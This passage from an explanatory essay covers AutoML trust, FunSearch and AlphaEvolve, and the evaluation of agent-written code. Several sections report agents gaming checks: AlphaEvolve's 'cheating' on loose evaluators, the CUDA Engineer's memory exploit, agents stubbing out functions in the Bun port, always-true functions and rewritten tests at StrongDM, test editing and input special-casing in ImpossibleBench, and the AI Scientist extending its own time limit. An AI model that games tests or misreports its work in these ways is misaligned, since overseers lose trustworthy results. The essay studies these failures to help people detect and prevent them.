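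Dissatisfied users often keep the tool but limit its role. Hasebrook and colleagues report from earlier studies that practitioners often take the automatic model as a baseline and continue tuning by hand. Some acknowledged that the models performed well but refused to use them because they did not want to be accountable for something they did not understand. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xin and colleagues, which found that others go back to models they built themselves when the risks are high. *Whither AutoML?* (2021), based on interviews with sixteen users, adds that charts of the search did not create enough trust in high-stakes industrial work, where people had to justify how and why they had chosen a model.

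This caution affects how widely people use the tools. *AutoML Adoption* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 to 30 per cent of survey respondents did not use AutoML at all and another 50 to 60 per cent used it only in part. Interviewees wanted to understand the system and know whether it was correct, though high computing costs also held them back.

All these studies record what people say they do, and none measures how many faulty models users caught or how many good ones they rejected. Most of the interviews also took place before language-model agents could write and run pipelines. Participants with years of experience may check more than the beginners companies advertise the tools to.

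In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) audited eight AutoML tools, four code libraries and four with graphical interfaces, by working through hiring data as a non-expert might. Few showed how a model's results differed between groups of applicants. This matters because a model can be accurate overall and still select, say, 40 of every 100 men but 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. Most gave users no meaningful way to override or adjust how the tool handled fairness, and they did little to expose proxy variables, such as a postcode that reveals an applicant's ethnicity. Users had to find such problems themselves, often without the training to know what to look for.

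Narayanan recommends adding charts, warnings and controls for fairness. These would help users who already know which groups to compare, but no single measure defines what is fair. When the proportion of qualified applicants differs between groups, several common definitions of fairness conflict, so the employer has to decide before the search begins which one the model should satisfy.

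## Program search against an automatic scorer

An AutoML tool usually returns a model that nobody can follow, but a tool that searches for ordinary computer code sometimes returns a program short enough to read. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described one such tool, FunSearch, which had beaten the best known results on a problem in pure mathematics. When they read one of its programs, they noticed a pattern they had not set the search to look for, and they used it to improve the result further.

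### How FunSearch builds a cap set

The vectors in this problem are lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three add up to zero, counting 3 as 0. For n = 2, the vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which counts as (0,0). Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be, but they have exact answers only up to n = 6.

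A cap set is hard to find, but a computer can check one easily. For any two vectors in the set, exactly one other vector brings the total to zero, so the computer can go through every pair and confirm that this third vector is not in the set. A set of 512 vectors has only 130,816 pairs.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues explain that they wrote most of the program themselves. Their code starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete a forbidden triple. FunSearch writes only the priority function, which takes a vector and returns a number. The first version gives every vector the same priority. If ties go to whichever vector comes first in numerical order, the code collects all the vectors made of 0s and 1s, which in eight dimensions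 form a cap set of 256 vectors.

FunSearch is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model makes the changes. Each round has five steps:

1. FunSearch picks two priority functions, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the better one last.
2. The language model writes version 2.
3. The fixed code uses version 2 to build a set.
4. The evaluator discards the function if it runs too long, uses too much memory or gives an invalid result. Otherwise the score is the size of the set.
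5. FunSearch stores the function and its score for use in later prompts.

Among functions with the same scores, FunSearch favours shorter ones. It also keeps several separate populations of programs, and every four hours it replaces the worst half of these populations with copies of good programs from the others. The experiments used about a million samples from the language model.

Language models often write plausible code that is wrong, but here the fixed code skips any vector that would break the rule, so a bad priority function still produces a valid set, though a small one. In eight dimensions, only four of FunSearch's 140 runs found a cap set of 512 vectors. The previous record was 496.

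### A symmetry that the researchers noticed in the code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also studied how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity C is the upper limit of cₙ^(1/n) as n increases. Mathematicians have proved that C is at most 2.756. They raise the lower bound by constructing admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones.

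FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 coordinates each, which raised the lower bound slightly. The researchers then read the priority function and saw that it grouped the coordinates, numbered 0 to 11, into four triples: (0, 4, 8), (1, 5, 9), (2, 6, 10) and (3, 7, 11). They checked the vectors and found that rotating the three values in any triple left the set unchanged.

The researchers then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry. Each of the four groups of coordinates has three rotations, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so choosing one vector can determine up to 81 at once. The smaller search space let FunSearch handle more coordinates.

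| Admissible set | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|
| Best before FunSearch | 2.2180 |
| 12 coordinates, unrestricted search | 2.2184 |
| 15 coordinates, symmetric sets only | 2.2195 |
| 24 coordinates, symmetric sets only | 2.2202 |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, though the new bound is still far below the upper bound of 2.756. About four-fifths of the gain came after they read the code and found a better space to search. They did not need to read it to check the first set, because the evaluator had already established that the set was valid.

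### Why the program is readable when the set is not

The largest of these sets contains 237,984 vectors of 24 numbers each, or about 5.7 million digits. A person could look through them for weeks without seeing the symmetry, but the program that generates them is only a few lines long.

A short program can generate the set only if the set is far from random. A program of 1,000 characters takes up at most 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such programs. Writing out 5.7 million digits, each 0, 1 or 2, takes about nine million bits, so 1,000-character programs can generate almost none of the possible lists of that length. Any list that such a program does generate must follow rules contained in the program, where a reader can see them without having to infer them from the digits.

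A short design can still be hard to understand, as Thompson's 1,800-bit circuit showed. Unlike that circuit, a Python program has a meaning fully defined by the language, and it uses operations that programmers already know. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that a language model trained on human code tends to write code with similar traits, which nothing in older methods of evolving programs encouraged.

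Their second problem, online bin packing, is an example of what a reader can learn from such code. Items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed size, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's functions typically choose that bin only when the item would almost fill it, and otherwise choose one that will have more space left. This avoids small gaps that no later item is likely to fill. In tests with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent for best fit.

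### What AlphaEvolve added

In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a successor, AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One Python function of up to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time for each evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
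| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores it can optimise | One | Several |

The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies an evaluator. The evaluator can save time by giving harder tests only to candidates that pass the easy ones. A second language model can grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity, so users can make readability part of the score.

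One target was a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices or worked only in a special number system. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched numerically for multiplication methods. Such searches tend to return answers that are only approximately right, so the evaluator rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the method was exact.

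Novikov and colleagues also tried more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Google published these constructions, so anyone can check them. The open-source tool introduced in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on Google's software.

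### A scheduling rule that engineers can read

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. Its data centres run a scheduler called Borg, which assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, the processors are wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. If c is the fraction of a machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and m is the fraction of its free memory, the machine's score is

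−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, and three machines have room for it:

| Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 GB | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.1 |
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |

The third machine scores worst because the job would leave it with 18 free processors and only 2 gigabytes of memory. The last two terms in the formula cause this, since their sum is smallest when c and m are equal. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. An engineer can work this out from the formula. They can also see that it would divide by zero for a job that requested no memory, and then check whether such jobs occur.

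Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, because its code performed better and offered "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". Besides reading the code, they tested the scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured its effect after deployment. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. The rule can do little harm because it ranks only machines that Borg has already found capable of running the job.

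The other projects limited the search or checked its results in similar ways:

- AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a specialised chip. AlphaEvolve could change how the kernel divided its work into blocks but not the mathematics, and engineers kept half of the input sizes for testing.
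- It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPU chips. It proposed the change in Verilog, the language that chip designers use, and they confirmed that it was correct. Other design software later found the same saving independently.
- It sped up another kernel by 32 per cent by editing code that a compiler had generated for debugging, not for people to edit. Tests on random inputs checked each change during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was right for every input.

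All these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

### How mathematicians used it

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve, which was applied to 67 problems. The two ways differ in how much a person can learn from the resulting code.

In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for a good construction within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. Each new program starts from the best construction so far and tries to improve it. The final construction may come from a chain of specialised programs. Georgiev and colleagues say these programs are not easy to interpret, though mathematicians can still study the construction itself. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve must write one program that works for every size of the problem, and the evaluator scores it on many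 sizes. This is harder, but it can reveal a general pattern. Georgiev and colleagues got more interpretable programs when they showed AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small sizes.

Good scores at many sizes do not prove that a pattern always holds. For one three-dimensional problem, a second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof for AlphaEvolve's construction, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

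The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve found that expert advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results, even though the evaluator stayed the same. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to build a set that left out as many of q² points as possible. At first it left out only about q log q. When the mathematicians told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5, it found one. In a related problem, Tao simplified one of AlphaEvolve's constructions by hand and got a better result than the tool had.

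### Closing loopholes in the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some candidates exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models, or evaluators that checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold.

As an example of the second kind of flaw, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, though it is negative between them. Checking more points only makes the search find a function that oscillates faster, much as Urania placed narrow resonances at the frequencies its evaluator sampled.

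A limit on the function's slope closes this loophole. If the slope is never steeper than L and the checked points are a distance h apart, every other point is within h/2 of a checked one, so the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest checked point. An evaluator that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every checked point therefore rules out negative values everywhere. It will also reject some valid functions that come close to zero, but a search for new constructions can usually tolerate losing a few good candidates.

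Even an exact evaluator can guide the search badly. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the pairs that touched, since a count gives a near miss no more credit than a wide gap. On other problems, AlphaEvolve tended toward trivial solutions, and the researchers had to design an evaluator that excluded these.

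In the 2025 paper, preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. The 2025 paper's problems came from published mathematics, where the conditions were already written down, which may explain much of the difference. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to supply working code and their own evaluation metrics, so many of them will have to find hidden constraints themselves.

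### The CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors. The specification was an existing program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A new kernel had to give the same results in less time. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

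Sakana published the kernels, and outsiders who tested them could not reproduce the gains. The company then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Its statement, reprinted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, credits a reader, @main_horse, with identifying the problem.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes one flaw of this type in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. The evaluator first runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in memory. If it then reads the new kernel's output from the same memory, a kernel that does nothing will appear to have produced the right answer very quickly. Other candidate programs called PyTorch's existing functions instead of using a new kernel, or contained a new kernel but never ran it.

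Sakana's researchers later examined the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their search on 200 KernelBench tasks produced an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the false speed-ups were as high as 50 to 120 times. These figures come from new experiments, so they do not directly correct the February claims, but they show how much a few faulty tasks can inflate an average.

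Many of the faults were in the tasks themselves. Lange and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. In some, the PyTorch program was needlessly slow and so easy to beat. In others, the correct outputs were so small that a kernel that always returns zero could pass, because its error would be within the evaluator's tolerance.

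### How later kernel evaluators guard against this

Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting values and measures its speed in more than one way. A kernel written for one input should therefore fail. On these tasks their search still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

The researchers also used language models to check each kernel before testing it on a graphics processor. Three specialised checkers looked for compilation errors (right 82 per cent of the time), faulty memory access (80 per cent) and wrong numerical results (73 per cent). These figures are uncertain because each checker was tuned on only 30 kernels, half of them faulty. A checker that is wrong about a quarter of the time can filter out bad candidates to save testing, but it can't replace the tests.

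*CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a system with more direct protection. File permissions stop the agent from changing the scripts that test and time its kernels. The evaluator blocks calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions, and the agent has no web search. The timing code also waits for the graphics processor to finish. A program can hand work to the processor and continue immediately, so a timer that doesn't wait may measure only how long it took to start the job.

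The evaluator then compares each kernel's output with the reference on five random inputs. By the formula for tests without failures, five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. The test is more useful than this suggests, because many faulty kernels give wrong answers on almost every input, but it is poor at detecting kernels that fail only on unusual values.

Physical limits provide another check that does not require reading the code. If a kernel has to fetch 3 gigabytes from memory that delivers 3 terabytes a second, it needs at least a millisecond. A shorter measured time means the kernel skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong. The Stanford lab also advises checking whether a claimed speed makes sense.

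In more recent projects, people control the evaluator and agents write the kernels. The agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) may edit only the kernel, while the tests, data and reference programs stay fixed. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), people supplied the evaluation rules and set the criteria for accepting a kernel. Agents wrote the code, investigated why it was slow and summarised failed attempts.

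## Large codebases written against a test suite

A GPU kernel is short, and its reference program defines exactly what it must compute. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used the same kind of specification for a program of more than half a million lines. He had AI agents translate Bun, a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he supervised about 50 agent workflows by himself and that the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

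He wanted to change languages because Bun kept having memory errors. Sometimes it used memory it had already released, released the same memory twice, or failed to release memory it no longer needed. Rust's compiler rejects the first two kinds of error, except in code marked "unsafe", and Rust normally releases memory automatically once nothing needs it.

### How the old program specified the new one

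The agents worked from two specifications, the Zig code and Bun's test suite. Sumner told them to translate the Zig code, 535,496 lines excluding comments, file by file with as few changes in behaviour as possible. The test suite was in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could run against either version of Bun. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks.

Some of what Rust required was not explicit in the Zig code. Rust programmers often have to state in the code how long a piece of data stays in use, which Zig programmers keep track of themselves. Before the translation began, agents traced the use of every data field and recorded their conclusions in a table. Sumner also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents.

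The work then went through five stages:

1. Agents translated three files as a trial.
2. They translated all 1,448 files, with as many as 64 agents working at once. None of the code ran yet.
3. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They got Bun's individual commands to run.
5. They ran the tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on six platforms.

In the third stage, some agents gamed Sumner's instruction to get the code to compile by replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stubs. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within a few hours.

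### What people and agents reviewed

One agent wrote each change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a system library to close a data channel and then immediately freed the channel's memory. The library closes channels a moment later, so it would have used memory that had already been freed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

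Sumner could not read all the million lines that the port added. He compared many of them with the Zig originals, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and confirmed that the tests were running and none had been skipped. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

The new Bun is ordinary code, unlike Thompson's circuit. Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust translation, and his side-by-side samples look nearly identical. Any one part is easy to read, but there is too much code for one person to read it all.

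### Faults that appeared after the tests passed

By July the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. Sumner describes four of them:

| Zig version | Rust version | Where the fault appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Always ran an update written inside an assertion | Left the update out of release builds | Some web pages failed to reload during development |
| Ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text | Crashed | UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes |
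| Could store 8.4 million long filenames | Could store 270,272 | Large projects |
| Processed colour codes before inserting text | Processed them afterwards | A stray "r" after package names |

Sumner says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. For example, a person comparing the two versions of the assertion line by line could easily miss the difference. The fault did not occur in debug builds, so only a test on a release build could reveal it.

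The filename limit was too low because an agent had set the size of a storage block to 64, where the original used 2,048. The agent left a comment saying that the number was temporary, so anyone who read that line would have known it was unfinished, but a test would have needed more than 270,000 filenames to expose the mistake. The lower limit also revealed an old indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

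Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He also has an interest, since Sumner's article presents leaving Zig as an improvement, and he calls the code "unreviewed" despite the agents' reviews and Sumner's own reading. But his point about the tests is sound, because passing them shows only that the new program matches the old one in the behavior they cover, and users had been finding bugs outside it.

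Rust's compiler partly addresses his concern, because it checks for memory errors even in code that no test reaches. About 4 per cent of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler checks less. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. However, the compiler cannot detect a wrong filename limit, and the 19 faults counted are only those that someone has noticed. After the port, the team began feeding Bun's parsers automatically generated inputs, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes.

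The new version was soon widely used. Willison found in July that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was already running it, though other Bun users could get it only as a preview release. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" the change in Claude Code.

### Software factories with hidden scenarios

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further. Justin McCarthy (2026), its chief technology officer, explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that its AI team, founded in July 2025, forbids people to write or review code. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer. Willison, who saw a demonstration, reports that the programmer Dan Shapiro calls this level of automation the "Dark Factory", after factories where robots work without lights.

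Ordinary tests soon failed as a specification. According to McCarthy, agents took shortcuts such as writing a function that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test but is useless. Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a complete task from a user's point of view, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges whether each attempt at a scenario would satisfy the user. The team's main measure is

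satisfaction = attempts that would probably satisfy the user / all attempts

The team measures success as a fraction because much of its software contains language models, so the same scenario can succeed once and fail the next time. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of the outside services its products depend on, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. It can also use them to simulate failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

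Satisfaction measures how well the software handles the tasks that someone thought to describe. It gives a small annoyance and a serious security failure equal weight, so a product could score 99.9 per cent while one attempt in a thousand gives a stranger access to a company's files. An imitation of Okta that differs from the real service could also hide a fault. After a few hours of clean runs, the rule of three would give a tight upper limit on the failure rate, but only for use that resembles the scenarios, and attackers deliberately do things that ordinary users don't.

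The scenarios may also be less independent than they seem. McCarthy writes that specifications and scenarios "drive" the agents until the code converges. If the agents keep revising their code until satisfaction is high, the scenarios are no longer a held-out test, even if the agents never read the scenarios themselves.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does and that existing regulation is not ready for this. When a person approves a change, a customer or a court can ask that person why, but at StrongDM they could ask only why the team trusted its scenarios. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security failures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scenarios have worked.

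### How often tests reject correct programs

One of Bun's tests failed because the Rust version could read more deeply nested files than the Zig version it replaced. The test supplied a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message, because the Zig version could not read a file that deep. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file.

OpenAI has measured how common such faults are in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies long used to compare their models. Each task comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the problem and the code before the repair, and its solution must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently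 in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks.

They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required details the description did not mention. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour the description did not specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

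OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The method was also unlikely to find tests that were too weak, because a model that passes weak tests appears to have succeeded, and OpenAI would not have selected those tasks.

Models had also seen some of the answers to the hidden tests during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option named "edit_only" that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

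OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable.

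This time OpenAI also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers in 4.1 per cent. These tasks matter most to someone who plans to use code without reading it, because an incomplete repair can pass. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

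The faults are probably more common in these benchmarks than in a suite like Bun's. OpenAI points out that the original programmers wrote many of the tests to check one specific fix, often after long discussions that the model never sees. Bun's tests had already run against a working program, and most of them checked behaviour that the new version was supposed to keep.

### Tests that contradict the task

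A faulty test can also show whether an agent follows its instructions or just tries to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. They either changed a single expected answer, so that a test might require a program to report that 7 is not prime, or added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that the same input had to give two different results.

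For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the original repair failed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. They were instructed not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. Any agent that passed had therefore disobeyed its instructions.

When one expected answer in the tests was altered, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54 per cent. GPT-5 also passed 54 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks when the tests contradicted each other, but only 2.9 per cent of the shorter puzzles when one expected answer was altered.

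The agents used four methods. Some edited the tests. Others recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or counted calls to a function and changed the result on the second call. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two different expected answers.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects:

- On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92 per cent under a looser prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest one. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt reduced its rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.
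- When agents could flag a task for a person and stop work, GPT-5's rate on those tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Opus 4.1 improved much less.
- Making the tests read-only prevented editing but not the other tricks.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

The last result supports StrongDM's decision to hide its scenarios, but the audits suggest a drawback. An agent that cannot see the tests has no way to learn that they require a function called "get_annotation".

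Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude models to identify the cheating from records of the agents' work. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases in the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent in the SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files. In one missed case, an agent kept an outdated setting that the task required it to replace, and claimed this was for compatibility with older software. These figures do not measure the accuracy of Bun's reviewing agents, which had a different job and used a newer model, but they are a reason not to rely on such reviewers alone.

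In the study, newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models improved less. The newest models tested date from August 2025, so the cheating rates may not apply to 2026 agents. These rates also do not measure how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. The experiment shows that a model can understand a task well enough to solve it and still write code that contradicts the task in order to pass a test.

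### Review when agents write most of the code

Most companies have not forbidden people to read code, but the amount of code can also keep them from reading it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into a project's code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

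| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. After allowing for company-wide changes, the researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to AI. Even this estimate is uncertain because they could not randomly assign developers to use AI.

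The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it. For a group the paper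 calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests even though humans reviewed less. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Both figures should have risen if the agents had been producing a lot of code that quickly and obviously failed. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because reviewers who approve more changes without comment will also let more bad ones through.

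However, a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Roughly,

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × chance that a fault leads to a revert

The revert rate can stay the same even if the share of faulty changes doubles. If 4 per cent of changes are faulty and half of those are reverted, the rate is 2 per cent. If 8 per cent are faulty and a quarter of those are reverted, it is still 2 per cent. Less careful reading could both raise the share of faulty changes and lower the share of faults that lead to reverts. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. Revert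 rates also do not count security holes that nobody has found yet, or code that works today but will be hard to change later.

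## Research agents that design AI systems

A research agent can return a method for training an AI model, the trained model, and a paper explaining both, whereas a coding agent returns a program. People give the research agent a goal and often a metric, and it decides which experiments to run. Unlike pipeline-search tools, which choose from a menu of algorithms and settings, it can write new training code and build its own data. People can read the code and the paper, but not the model. Even if they know that the agent trained a model on 2,000 examples of honest answers, they still don't know what the model will say in situations the examples don't cover.

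Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist in 2024. It wrote machine-learning papers from start to finish, using code templates that people had written. In some runs, it altered its own code to give its experiments more time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that its successor, AI Scientist-v2, works without templates and searches through a branching tree of experiments. Sakana submitted three of the successor's papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

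Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak form of evaluation. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

### Ten safety failures turned into scores

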